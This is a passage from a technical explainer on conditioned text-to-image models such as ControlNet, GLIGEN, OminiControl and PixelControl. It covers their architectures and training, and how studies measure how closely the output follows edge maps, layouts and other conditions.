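Developers therefore need to measure validity and correctness separately. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, ordinary masking guaranteed the format of the smallest model's answers to school mathematics problems, but about 85% of those answers were wrong.

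## How do ControlNet and layout-conditioned models build control into the network?

Most conditioned image models start from a pretrained text-to-image model, freeze its weights and train an extra component that feeds in the user's edge map, sketch or layout. The network follows the condition because doing so reduced its error during training. Users choose the condition and how strongly it applies, but they can't see how the network resolves conflicts between the condition and the prompt.

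### Why ControlNet leaves the original model alone

Much of this design comes from ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). They wanted Stable Diffusion to follow pictures such as edge maps, depth maps, scribbles and stick figures that show a person's pose. Training examples for some of these are easy to make, because a program can find the edges in a captioned photograph to produce a matching set of edge map, photograph and caption. They made three million sets this way.

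Other conditions have far fewer examples. The largest datasets for poses or the shapes of surfaces had about 100,000 images, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Continuing to train the whole model on so few images can make it lose much of what it learned before.

ControlNet freezes the original model, so training never changes its weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, a network that condenses the noisy image into coarser grids and then expands it again. It has 12 encoder blocks for condensing, one middle block and 12 decoder blocks for expanding. ControlNet copies the encoder and the middle block and trains only the copy and a few connecting layers. A small four-layer network shrinks the conditioning image from 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid, which enters the copy along with the noisy image. ControlNet then adds the copy's outputs to the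 frozen decoder's inputs.

ControlNet's copy of the encoder starts with everything the original learned about images, which helps it recognize what an edge map shows. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala replaced each copied block with a single simple layer, the model could interpret the condition only if the prompt described the scene.

In *ControlNet-XS*, Zavadski, Feiden and Rother (2023) suggest another reason why the copy needs so much knowledge. The copy runs alongside the frozen encoder and receives information about what the frozen network has done only through the noisy image at the next denoising step. Until then, it has to predict what the frozen network is doing. They compare it to a satellite navigation system that receives the car's position ten seconds late. Their design connects the two networks at every block, which removes most of the need for prediction. The controlling network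 can then have 6.5 times fewer parameters than ControlNet's, and it trains and runs about twice as fast.

### A block that starts out unchanged

To add a condition to one block of a network, ControlNet calculates

y = F(h; Θ) + Z₂(F(h + Z₁(c); Θ′))

- h is the grid of features that enters the block, and c is the condition in the same form.
- F(h; Θ) is the output of the original block, with its frozen weights Θ.
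- Z₁ is a zero convolution. It multiplies the numbers in each cell of the grid by weights and adds a constant, and all these weights and constants start at zero. Its result goes into the copy together with h.
- F(…; Θ′) is the copy. Its weights Θ′ equal Θ at first, but training can change them.
- Z₂ is a second zero convolution, which passes the copy's result on to the frozen network.

In Stable Diffusion, the condition goes through Z₁ once, at the start of the copy, and each of the 13 copied blocks has its own Z₂.

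A small example shows what the zeros do. Suppose each grid is a single number and the block simply doubles it. Let h = 3 and c = 1, and leave out the constants. With w₁ and w₂ as the weights of the two zero convolutions, the output is

y = 2 × 3 + w₂ × 2 × (3 + w₁ × 1)

Both weights start at zero, so y = 6, the same output the original block would produce. The new parts can't degrade the image at this point.

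A layer full of zeros can still learn, a point that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also addresses. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight, this effect depends on the input, not on the weight's current value. The input to Z₂ is the copy's result, 6, so changing w₂ would change the output even though w₂ is now zero.

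Suppose the output should have been 7. If the error is ½(y − 7)² and each step moves the weights by 0.01 times the gradient, the first two steps go as follows:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.098 |
| The copy's own weight | 2 | 2 | 2.001 |
| w₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Output y | 6 | 6.36 | 6.59 |
| Part of y that comes from the condition | 0 | 0 | 0.00015 |

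Only w₂ changes in the first step. The copy and w₁ can affect the output only through w₂, which is zero during that step, so they begin to learn in the second step.

This works because the copy is already a functioning network. If its weights also started at zero, the input to Z₂ would be zero, and none of these weights would change. Starting the connecting layers with random weights would avoid that problem but would feed noise into the frozen network and damage the copy early in training. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala tried random weights, the results fell to about the level of the version without a copy.

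### What training rewards

ControlNet's training objective is the same as the original model's, with the condition as an additional input. Training minimizes the average squared error of the noise estimate:

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, prompt, condition)‖²

No part of the formula compares the finished image with the edge map.

The network learns to use the condition because it makes the noise easier to estimate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *GLIGEN* for their layout-conditioned model. In a very noisy picture, the network can't detect the boundary between a cupcake and its tray. An edge map supplies that boundary, so using it reduces the network's error in estimating the noise.

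If the prompt says "a house by a lake", the network doesn't have to recognize the house from its outline in the condition. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala therefore randomly replaced half of the prompts with empty text, so that the copy had to learn to recognize objects from the condition alone. Classifier-free guidance typically replaces only one prompt in ten.

Freezing the original model also reduces the computation needed for training. A training step with ControlNet takes only about 34% more time and 23% more memory than an ordinary Stable Diffusion training step, even though the network is much larger. Learning a condition can still take a long time. According to Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, the edge model took about 600 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, while a model for surface shapes took about 100.

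### Guidance when there is no prompt

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates made with and without the prompt. If the user supplies an edge map but no prompt, the two estimates are identical and guidance has no effect, unless one of them leaves out the edge map.

If both estimates include the edge map, they are the same number e, and the formula gives ω·e + (1 − ω)·e = e. The weight ω cancels out, which removes the guidance and makes the pictures worse. Including the map in only the first estimate exaggerates its entire effect and makes the guidance too strong.

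Zhang, Rao and Agrawala include the edge map only in the first estimate, but they weight the connections between the copy and the frozen network by

wᵢ = 64/hᵢ

where hᵢ is the width of the grid in block i. The connections for the coarse 8 × 8 grid therefore count eight times as much as those for the fine 64 × 64 grid. They call this resolution weighting and report that it reduces the guidance to a suitable strength. It is for cases with no prompt or a vague one.

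### The step at which the network begins to follow

ControlNet learns to follow its condition abruptly. In one training run, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala tested the model at regular intervals with the outline of an apple. After 6,100 steps it still produced a good picture that ignored the outline, but by step 6,133 its picture followed the outline. They call this "sudden convergence" and usually saw it between 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

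*Diffusion Tuning* (2024) confirms the jump with measurements. It extracts conditions such as depth maps from real images, generates new images from those conditions, and then extracts the conditions again from the new images. The similarity between the two sets of conditions rises suddenly at a certain point in training.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala link the phenomenon to the zero convolutions, which explain why the pictures look good from the beginning. The small example suggests that the condition has little effect at first because its contribution to the output depends on the product of w₁ and w₂, which are both still tiny. *ControlNeXt* (2024) also attributes the slow start to the zero convolutions, as well as to the original model being completely frozen. Its design changes both, and the model starts to follow the condition after a few hundred steps.

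In *CtrLoRA*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) found another cause in the small network that shrinks the condition before it enters the copy. This condition encoder starts with random weights, so at first it turns an edge map into numbers the copy can't use. They replaced it with the pretrained network that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images. This network can already represent a picture, and the copy's weights already suit its output because the original encoder worked with images compressed in the same way.

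With the new encoder, the sudden jump no longer appeared. Instead, pictures from training steps 2,000 to 3,000 alternated between following the condition and ignoring it. The new encoder improved results most when there was little training data. For line drawings, a measure of the difference between the condition and the output fell from 0.622 to 0.393 with 1,000 training images, but only from 0.264 to 0.248 with 100,000.

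Their version keeps the zero convolutions and the frozen model, so these two features alone can't cause the jump. They may still contribute to the delay. To find out how much each cause matters, researchers would have to change the encoder, the zero convolutions and the freezing one at a time in the same training set-up.

CtrLoRA reduces the training needed to add a new kind of condition. Xu, He and colleagues first trained one shared ControlNet on nine conditions, which took about 6,000 hours on consumer graphics processors. For each further condition, a developer adds a LoRA, a set of small trainable corrections to the network's large weight tables. The LoRA adds 37 million parameters instead of 361 million, and training it usually requires only 1,000 example pairs and less than an hour on a single processor. Conditions that involve colour took longer to learn than those that involve only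 shape and position.

### How a layout enters the network

A network can align an edge map with an image cell by cell because the two have the same shape, but it needs another way to use a layout, which is only a list.

GLIGEN turns each box into a token. The text encoder that processes the prompt converts the label into numbers, and a fixed formula based on sines and cosines does the same for the box's corners. A small network then combines the two:

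token = MLP(text(label), Fourier(corners))

The teacher's layout of three trays and six cupcakes would become nine tokens. The six cupcake tokens would share a label but have different corner coordinates.

These tokens influence the image through attention. In attention, each token gives every other token a score and takes in a weighted average of their contents, in which higher scores count for more. Every block of Stable Diffusion already contains one attention layer in which the parts of the image exchange information and another in which they take in the prompt. GLIGEN freezes both and inserts a new layer between them:

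v ← v + β · tanh(γ) · attention([v, box tokens])

In this formula, v is the features of the image, and the program keeps only the part of the result that belongs to the image. The network learns the gate γ, which starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layer has no effect at the beginning of training. This serves the same purpose as ControlNet's zero convolutions. The setting β is 1 during training, and the user can change it during generation.

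Earlier layout-conditioned models usually learned a separate list of numbers for each category in their training data, such as the 80 object categories in the COCO dataset, so they couldn't place objects from other categories. GLIGEN processes labels with a text encoder, so it can place a "blue jay" or a "croissant" even when its layout training covered only COCO's categories. The image model it builds on, such as Stable Diffusion, must still have learned what a croissant looks like.

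### Layout models trained from scratch

*LayoutDiffusion* (2023) describes a diffusion model built from the start to use layouts. One part of the network combines information across the boxes, so that the representation of a cup can reflect the table beneath it. Another part supplies each area of the image with information about the boxes, including their positions and sizes. Because such a model doesn't have to fit around an existing network, its design can center on the layout.

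Its disadvantage is that it must learn what everything looks like from images labeled with boxes. One of its two datasets had about 40,000 training images after filtering. In the other, it used only object categories that occurred at least 2,000 times, so it could not learn rarer ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested how much a pretrained model helps with rare objects, using LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, many of which have fewer than five training examples. GLIGEN had learned layouts only from COCO, while an older model called LAMA had trained on LVIS itself. GLIGEN scored 6.4 and LAMA 2.0 on a measure of whether a detector finds the right objects in the right places. Real photographs scored only 25.2, but that was still far above both models.

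Adapting a pretrained model also shortens training. *LayoutDiffuse* (2023) adapts one to take maps of facial features as input and trains it for 30 passes through the images, compared with 200 and 500 passes for two other diffusion models on the same task.

Attention makes it easy to add boxes, but it can mix up which description belongs to which object. *Rethinking The Training And Evaluation of Rich-Context Layout-to-Image Generation* (2024) connects the image features inside each box directly to that box's description. Where two boxes overlap, the network handles each combination of area and description separately. This matters when the labels are long, as in "a chocolate cupcake with a candle" next to "a vanilla cupcake with sprinkles".

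### Condition tokens in the same sequence

Many newer image models, such as FLUX.1, use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes its input as a sequence of tokens. FLUX.1 turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, or 1,024 in total, and puts the prompt's tokens in the same sequence. Attention runs over all of them together.

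Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *OminiControl*, simply add the condition to this sequence. The model's own compression network turns an edge map or a reference photograph into tokens, and the sequence becomes

[image tokens; prompt tokens; condition tokens]

The original weights stay frozen, and a LoRA adapts the network to handle the new tokens. This adds 14.5 million parameters to a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.3 billion for a ControlNet on the same model.

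Tan, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the condition's features to the image's features cell by cell, as ControlNet does. The shared sequence gave a lower training error than addition. They attribute this to attention's ability to connect any part of the condition to any part of the image. With addition, a feature in the upper left of the condition can directly affect only the upper left of the image.

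Each token carries its coordinates in the grid, and these indicate whether the condition should line up with the image. For an edge map, a condition token gets the same coordinates as the image token in the same place. For a reference photograph, such as a picture of a shoe that should appear in a new scene, the program shifts the condition tokens' coordinates by the width of the grid, so the shoe doesn't have to stay where it was in the photograph. The shift made training faster and produced better results than shared coordinates did.

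*Laytrol* (2025) makes box tokens from encoded descriptions and coordinates, much as GLIGEN does, and uses them in FLUX-type models. *CreatiLayout* (2024) gives the layout its own set of transformer weights, alongside those for the image and the prompt. It found that a layout added through a small adapter had less influence than the prompt.

### Making condition tokens cheaper

A longer sequence takes more work at every denoising step. Adding an edge map as large as the image roughly doubles the number of tokens, and since attention compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies this quadratic growth as the method's main computational burden. But timings in *OminiControl2* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) showed that with one to four conditions, most of the time went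 into operations on individual tokens, which grow only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

One way to reduce the computation is to use fewer tokens for the condition. The program shrinks the condition image to half its width and height, which leaves a quarter of the tokens, and corrects their coordinates so that each token still matches the right part of the generated image. It can also drop tokens from parts of an edge map that contain no edges.

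The second is to process the condition once and reuse the result at every later step, since the edge map doesn't change. This failed at first because in ordinary attention the condition tokens also take in information from the noisy image, so their features shift slightly from step to step. Tan, Xue and colleagues trained the model with one-way attention, in which image tokens can take in the condition but not the reverse, so the condition's features stay the same at every step.

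With n denoising steps and a share r of the tokens, the computation for the condition should fall by a factor of n/r. For 28 steps and a quarter of the tokens, that factor is 28/0.25 = 112. The model still has to process the image at every step, so the overall gain is smaller, about 5.9 times when the user combines several conditions.

Later designs restrict attention further. In *Rethinking Multi-Condition DiTs* (2026), when the condition is something like an edge map, each image token attends only to the condition token at the same position. *InnoAds-Composer* (2026), a poster-making system, uses one-way attention and by default keeps only 20% of the tokens that describe lettering, 40% of those for style and 50% of those for the product. *Gated Condition Injection without Multimodal Attention* (2026) uses a form of attention that needs less computation, growing only in proportion to the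 length of the sequence. It is meant to run conditioned models on users' own devices, so that people don't have to upload private photographs or sketches.

### What the user can set

The user chooses the condition and can usually adjust its strength. ControlNet multiplies the copy's outputs by a strength α before adding them to the frozen network, so the copy has no effect when α = 0.

OminiControl has no such sum to scale, so it instead adds log(γ) to every attention score between an image token and a condition token. The user sets γ, which is unrelated to GLIGEN's gate. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so adding log(γ) multiplies the condition's exponentiated scores by γ. Suppose the exponentiated scores for one image token add up to 2 for the condition and 6 for everything else. The condition then gets 2/8, or 25%, of the attention.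 With γ = 3 it gets 6/12, or 50%, and with γ = 0.5 it gets 1/7, or about 14%.

Neither setting corresponds to a simple property of the image. An α of 0.5 halves the values that the copy contributes, but those values then pass through many more layers, so the image won't necessarily follow half of the lines, or follow all of them half as closely. Users have to try several values and look at the results.

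Timing is often easier to understand. GLIGEN can set β to 1 for the first part of denoising and to 0 for the rest, so the boxes determine where things go and the original model fills in the details without them. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala switched ControlNet off for the second half of the steps, the pictures followed the input shapes only loosely.

Users can also combine conditions, such as a depth map and a pose, by adding the outputs of two ControlNets. CtrLoRA lets users weight each condition separately.

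### When the condition and the prompt disagree

Users can't predict from any of these settings what will happen if the inputs conflict. The network also learns little about conflicts in training, because the edge map and caption in a training example usually describe the same photograph. Its behaviour in a conflict is a side effect of what it learned from examples where the inputs agreed.

*SemanticControl* (2025) reports that models such as ControlNet tend to follow the condition when it conflicts with the prompt. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a version of GLIGEN that takes the positions of a body's joints. They trained it only on people, so when the caption described a robot, it tended to draw a human. Switching off the new layers after the first fifth of the steps produced a robot in the right pose.

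A conflict can also arise because the network misinterprets the condition. In one of Zhang, Rao and Agrawala's examples, ControlNet seemed to interpret a drawing as farmland seen from above. Adding the prompt "a glass of water" didn't fully remove the fields from the picture. The drawing and the prompt were both clear, but the user couldn't see the network's mistaken interpretation of the drawing.

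*ReGround* (2024) found that once the user adds boxes, GLIGEN can leave out things that the prompt mentions, even when the boxes and prompt don't contradict each other. The paper calls this description omission. GLIGEN's new layer, which takes in the boxes, comes just before the one that takes in the prompt, so the boxes change the image's features before the prompt affects them.

Two conditions can also clash. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes how a depth map and an edge map may give conflicting guidance for the same area, which can distort objects or cancel one of the conditions. The problem is worse in crowded scenes, such as those captured by a car's camera.

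Some methods try to settle such conflicts automatically. SmartControl, as described in *SemanticControl*, trains a network to predict where the condition doesn't fit the prompt and weakens the condition there. This may improve the picture, but it adds a decision that users don't see unless the tool displays the predicted areas.

ControlNet makes it fairly easy to find out afterwards what the condition contributed. It keeps the original model intact, so a user can generate the picture again from the same seed with the condition's strength set to zero and get exactly what the original model would have made from the prompt. If a tree appears in both versions, the edge map wasn't needed to produce it. If the tree appears only with the edge map, the map made the difference, but the comparison can't show whether the network recognized a tree in the lines or drew one to fill the space between them.

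## How closely do conditioned models follow the condition?

Conditioned models usually match the large shapes in a condition, but they often miss small objects, exact outlines and overlapping objects. Newer models follow conditions much more closely than ControlNet does. The size of the improvement is harder to establish because the scores depend on the program that measures the match.

### Extracting the condition again

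The usual test, which *Diffusion Tuning* used to measure sudden convergence, starts with a program that extracts a condition from a photograph. The condition may be an edge map, a depth map or a map of segments (regions such as "sky" or "table"). After the model generates a picture from this condition, the program extracts the condition again from that picture, and a formula compares the two versions.

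For segments and boxes, the formula is usually intersection over union:

IoU = area that both regions cover / area that at least one of them covers

Suppose a layout has a cupcake box 10 units wide and 10 high, and the cupcake in the picture fills a box of the same size 2 units further to the right. The two boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The same shift lowers the IoU more for a smaller object, to 8/24, or 0.33, for a box 4 units wide and 4 high. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all the boxes or, for segments, over all the categories.

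For edges, researchers often use the F1 score, 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the picture's edges that are in the condition and r is the share of the condition's edges that appear in the picture. If a picture contains 80% of the condition's edges, but half of the picture's edges are extra, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8/1.3 = 0.62.

Because these tests take the condition from a photograph, at least one picture matches it perfectly. A person's sketch may have impossible proportions or perspective, so models may do worse on sketches than in these tests.

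### Small objects and exact outlines

*PixelControl* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its model with six others on 2,000 photographs. The model reached an mIoU of 0.594 for segments, against 0.350 for ControlNet, and an F1 score of 0.712 for edges, against 0.493. The best of the other models scored 0.522 for segments and 0.552 for edges.

They also separately scored the areas around objects that cover less than a tenth of the picture. ControlNet's average depth error was 45% over whole pictures but 149% in these areas, while PixelControl's was 14% in both. Segment outlines also matched less well in these areas, with scores falling from 0.36 to 0.30 for ControlNet and from 0.70 to 0.64 for PixelControl. Whole-picture scores can miss such failures because they depend mostly on the background and large objects.

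One cause is compression. Each cell of Stable Diffusion's grid represents 64 pixels, so a thin candle on a cupcake can get lost. PixelControl works on the pixels directly. For depth and segments, it also strengthens the condition's influence where the condition changes abruptly:

new influence = old influence × (1 + 2S)

S is close to 0 in smooth areas and high at boundaries. Where S is 1, the condition counts three times as much as usual. A second training objective compares the condition extracted from the generated picture with the original condition at four resolutions. The coarse comparisons check the overall layout and the fine ones check the outlines.

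### How fair is the comparison with ControlNet?

ControlNet runs on Stable Diffusion, whereas PixelControl builds on PixelDiT, a newer model with 1.3 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of PixelControl without their two additions to find out what those additions contribute.

| | ControlNet | Plain version | PixelControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of segments (higher is better) | 0.356 | 0.482 | 0.697 |
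| Distance between edges (lower is better) | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.451 | 0.223 | 0.143 |

The plain version already closes about three quarters of the gap in depth, over a third in outlines and 15% in edges. It was also trained on different data from ControlNet, so the base model alone doesn't account for these gains. Two competitors that run on the much larger FLUX.1 both scored below PixelControl, so a larger base model doesn't guarantee a better score either.

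The extraction programs also favour PixelControl. Lin and colleagues used the same three programs to make the training and test conditions and to score the results. Two of these, SAM 2 and Depth Anything 3, are newer than ControlNet, so ControlNet had never trained on their maps but had to follow them in the test.

PixelControl's second objective creates another advantage, because it rewards pictures from which an extraction program can recover the correct condition. For edges, that program is a modified version of Canny, the edge detector used to score the test. This objective alone reduced the distance between edges from 12.9 to 5.7, which is nearly all of the improvement. Some of that reduction may come from the model learning what Canny responds to instead of drawing better contours. Scoring the pictures with an unrelated edge detector, or asking people to compare them, would help settle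 this.

### When the detector limits the score

The program that reads the picture also makes mistakes. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, therefore also ran their detectors on the real photographs, which match their conditions by definition. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-labelled segments, these scored only 55.1 out of 100. Generated pictures are unlikely to score higher, so a score of 45 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

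For edges and depth, the same detector produces the condition and scores the result, so real photographs get a perfect score even when the detector is wrong. If it mistakes a shadow for an object, the mistake becomes part of the condition, and the new picture has to trigger the same mistake to score well.

Because this limit varies, some scores are misleading when compared directly. PixelControl scored 0.594 for segments, out of a maximum of 1 because its conditions came from the program that scored it. Lyu and colleagues' model scored lower on ADE20K, with 44.8 out of 100, but came closer to its limit, reaching 81% of what real photographs scored.

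The score of real photographs is a reference point rather than a strict limit, though Lyu and colleagues call it an upper bound. The detector could work better on a generated picture than on a cluttered photograph. One version of their model scored 49.98 for poses in artworks, close to the original images' 50.03.

### Training for a closer match

*ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the finished picture with the condition during training, which ControlNet does not do. A detector extracts the condition from a generated picture, and training reduces both the difference between the extracted and original conditions and the usual error in the predicted noise.

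Doing this for a complete generation would take too much memory, because training has to store the intermediate calculations of every denoising step. Fifty steps would need about 340 gigabytes, compared with 6.8 for one. ControlNet++ instead adds a little noise to a training photograph and has the network predict the finished picture in a single step. When there is a lot of noise, the prediction is too distorted for the detector to analyze, so the comparison covers only the last, least noisy part of generation.

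Lyu and colleagues wanted to train every step. Their method, condition preference optimization (CPO), teaches the model to prefer a correct condition to a slightly wrong one:

1. An existing model generates a picture from the correct condition for a training photograph.
2. A detector extracts the condition from this picture. It differs a little from the correct one because the model didn't follow the condition exactly.
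3. Training adds noise to the original photograph and has the network estimate this noise twice, once with each condition.
4. Training then makes the estimate with the correct condition better than the one with the flawed condition.

If d is the error with the correct condition minus the error with the flawed one, training minimizes

w · max(d + m, 0) + λ · (ordinary loss)

The weight w adjusts the strength of the first part, and m is the margin by which the error should be lower under the correct condition. If m is 0.01 and the errors are 0.200 and 0.205, then d is −0.005, and training widens the gap until it reaches 0.01. Training does not require a detector to read noisy pictures, so the method works at every noise level.

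Training the model to prefer whichever of two pictures follows the condition better would be more obvious, but it can also teach the model unrelated differences in colour, background and quality. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the picture with the better pose had a strange round object on the back of a motorcycle, which the model might have learned to imitate. This approach also took 20 generated pictures per pair to find a clear winner and loser, while CPO needs one.

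The table shows scores out of 100. The pose score measures how well a detector finds people's joints in the right places.

| | Segments (ADE20K) | Poses | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 32.6 | 72.5 | 34.7 |
| ControlNet++ | 43.6 | not tested | 38.0 |
| CPO | 44.8 | 88.0 | 39.3 |
| Real photographs | 55.1 | 92.5 | 100 |

ControlNet++ made the larger improvement for segments, and CPO then added about one point. The gain for poses is much larger, but the detector that measured it had also extracted the flawed poses for training. All three models remain far from a perfect score for edges.

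In a small user study, 15 people looked at 25 examples with soft edges and chose CPO's picture as the closest match 48% of the time, compared with 38% for ControlNet++ and 14% for a third model. The results for depth were similar. These results also suggest that CPO follows the condition more closely, and they don't rely on a detector.

Closer matching can reduce picture quality. When Lyu and colleagues removed the ordinary loss, the segment score rose to 46.0, but the pictures became less similar to real photographs by a standard statistical measure. Following the prompt more closely can also weaken the match to the condition. Raising the guidance weight from 3 to the usual 7.5 made the pictures match the prompt better but lowered the segment score from 46.4 to 44.8.

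### Giving the early steps more weight

Sangare, Maglo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Controllable Generation*, found a simpler change that needs no detector. They started from a known relationship between the error in the noise estimate and the error in the resulting guess at the finished picture:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = (αₜ²/σₜ²) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖²

The factor in front is about 0.01 near the start of generation, with αₜ = 0.1 and σₜ = 0.995, and about 99 near the end, with the two values reversed. Ordinary training therefore gives the same error in the picture nearly 10,000 times less weight near the start than near the end. But the early steps determine where things go in the picture, which is what a depth map or a layout is supposed to control.

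x₀-supervision measures the error in the picture directly. This is the same as multiplying the ordinary loss by σₜ²/αₜ², which cancels the factor of αₜ²/σₜ² that the ordinary loss applies to this error. With this change, ControlNet began to follow its conditions earlier in training, and its final mIoU for segmentation rose from 35.8 to 39.5. The gains for depth, edges and poses were much smaller.

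Results for other designs were mixed. OminiControl improved from 42.1 to 45.6 for segments but fell from 66.5 to 64.7 for poses. GLIGEN's score for placing objects in boxes rose from 30.7 to 33.3 when the boxes had text labels, but fell slightly when the boxes also had reference images. Sangare and colleagues kept the base model, data and number of training steps the same in each comparison, so the training objective probably caused the larger differences. Changes of a point or less could be due to chance.

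Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ControlNet's F1 score for edges is 0.49 in Lin and colleagues' test, 0.35 in Lyu and colleagues' and 0.09 in Sangare and colleagues'. The Sangare team trained its own ControlNet and counted only object outlines as edges, because edges inside objects depend heavily on the detector's settings.

### Why overlapping objects merge

Layouts cause a different kind of error when their boxes overlap. If one cupcake stands behind another, for example, the model may draw a single cupcake or a mixture of the two. This may be one reason the teachers still had to check pictures whose layouts they had approved.

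*OverLayBench* (2025) measures this problem with 4,052 layouts. It calculates the difficulty of a layout by adding up, for every pair of overlapping boxes,

IoU × similarity of the two descriptions

Two boxes with an IoU of 0.33 and identical descriptions add 0.33 to the total. If one box holds a cupcake and the other a candle, and the similarity of their descriptions is 0.7, they add only 0.23. Tests with two objects support the formula. The pictures got worse when the boxes overlapped more, and also when the descriptions were more similar but the overlap stayed the same.

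To score a picture, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, draws boxes around the objects in it. The program then pairs these with the requested boxes. The FLUX version of CreatiLayout, one of the best models in the test, had an mIoU of 71.2% on simple layouts and 54.5% on complex ones. In the areas where boxes overlap, its score fell from 49.8% to 29.0%.

The objects probably merge because the network receives two sets of instructions for the same area. If the descriptions are almost the same, only the coordinates distinguish the objects, and a plain list of boxes doesn't specify which object is in front. *CountLoop* (2025) tries to keep different objects' features from mixing by restricting each object's attention to its own region. This should work well for cupcakes that stand apart, but where two boxes overlap, the shared area belongs to both regions. *OccluRank*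 (2026) instead gives each box a rank, so the network also has information about how the objects overlap.

Training data may be another cause. In *OverLay++*, Aggarwal, Grover and colleagues (2026) point out that three existing layout datasets average only 1.8 to 3.9 objects per image, so models are rarely trained on crowded scenes. They collected about 500,000 images with an average of 6.6 objects, often close together or overlapping. They trained EliGen, a layout-conditioned model, once on its original data and once on the new data, from the same base model and for the same number of steps. The table gives the mIoU.

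| Test | Original data | OverLay++ data |
|---|---|---|
| OverLayBench, simple | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| OverLayBench, regular | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| OverLayBench, complex | 50.5% | 57.9% |
| DenseLayout | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The gains on OverLayBench are largest for complex layouts, as one would expect if a lack of crowded examples was the problem. But the gain on DenseLayout, another test with many objects, is only about one point. The two tests use different detectors, and the one in OverLayBench is from the Qwen family. A newer Qwen model drew the boxes in the OverLay++ data, so some of the larger gain on OverLayBench may come from learning to place objects the way Qwen draws boxes.

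Training with longer object descriptions lowered the score on complex layouts from 57.9% to 47.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues think this is because the text encoder for the boxes accepts only 77 tokens and may cut off the rest.

OverLayBench also describes training CreatiLayout on the full outline of each object, including the parts hidden behind others. This raised the score in overlapping areas from 32.5% to 37.7% on simple layouts but made almost no difference on complex ones.

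### Can people supply a good condition?

When ControlNet appeared in 2023, its developers asked 12 people to rank the results of five methods on 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch and 4.22 for picture quality. A smaller version without the copied encoder came second, with 4.09 and 3.93, and the older methods ranked lower. These rankings are relative, so even the top-ranked picture may be far from the sketch. The participants were given the sketches, so the study didn't test how hard it is to make one.

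*VersaGen* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 74.96% of 1,250 ControlNet trials, users found it "exceedingly difficult" to give the model full visual guidance. The trials involved 25 people aged 14 to 55 and 50 photographs. In each trial, the participant looked at a photograph and then tried to recreate it from memory by copying a ready-made prompt, preparing a visual condition, generating pictures and submitting one. The participant then told the program whether it had been easy to provide an effective condition.

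Participants were asked whether the task was easy, so their answers don't establish that they found it exceedingly difficult. About 937 of the 1,250 trials were apparently not easy, but because this counts trials rather than users, a few people who disliked drawing could have contributed many of them. Recreating a photograph from memory also differs from drawing one's own idea, where the user can leave out whatever they don't care about. The study is still useful evidence that drawing a whole scene is a burden, especially since participants spent an average of 67 seconds preparing each condition.

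VersaGen lets people draw only part of the scene, such as one object, and finds a suitable place for it. Preparing a drawing took 49 seconds on average. Five experts chose VersaGen's pictures as the closest to the photograph 51% of the time, compared with 30% for ControlNet and 19% for Stable Diffusion with only a prompt.

Chen and colleagues also found that following a drawing closely can be a disadvantage. Given rough sketches by amateurs, ControlNet and similar models sometimes reproduced the clumsy lines, producing an unrealistic bird, for example. VersaGen reduces the drawing's influence in the later denoising steps so that the prompt can correct the details. A measure based on edge detection would count these corrections as errors, even if the user prefers the result.

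## Which approach suits which job, and how can they be combined?

Inspection suits jobs where the prompt leaves out some of what the user wants. Hard rules suit requirements that a program can check exactly, and conditioning suits shapes and positions that are easier to show than to describe. Many jobs involve all three, so combining the approaches often makes sense.

| | Inspecting an intermediate | Hard rule | Conditioned network |
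|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | Nothing about the output, only that a person approved the plan | Every accepted output obeys the rule, if the checking program works correctly | Nothing, though the output usually resembles the condition |
| What the user can express | Anything the intermediate shows, including wishes that arise on seeing it | Anything a program can test precisely | Shapes, poses, positions and examples of a kind the network has trained on |
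| What the user learns about the output | What the system planned, which may or may not have caused the result | Which rule blocked or forced a choice | What the condition changed, if the user also generates a version without it |
| Where errors enter | The user overlooks a fault, or the renderer departs from the plan | The rule is wrong or incomplete, or the only allowed options are poor | The network misreads the condition, or the condition itself is wrong |
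| User effort | Checking every plan | Little, once the rule exists | Preparing a condition for each picture |
| Set-up cost | An interface and a readable stage | A precise rule and extra computing time | Training examples and computing time |

Hard rules give the most specific feedback. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026) points out that a rule check on a generated floor plan returns a named violation in a particular place. A score learned from architects' ratings can't identify which rule the plan broke. Similarly, a teacher who reads "the second tray has three cupcakes" knows what to fix, but couldn't work that out from a quality score of 0.71.

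### How errors multiply

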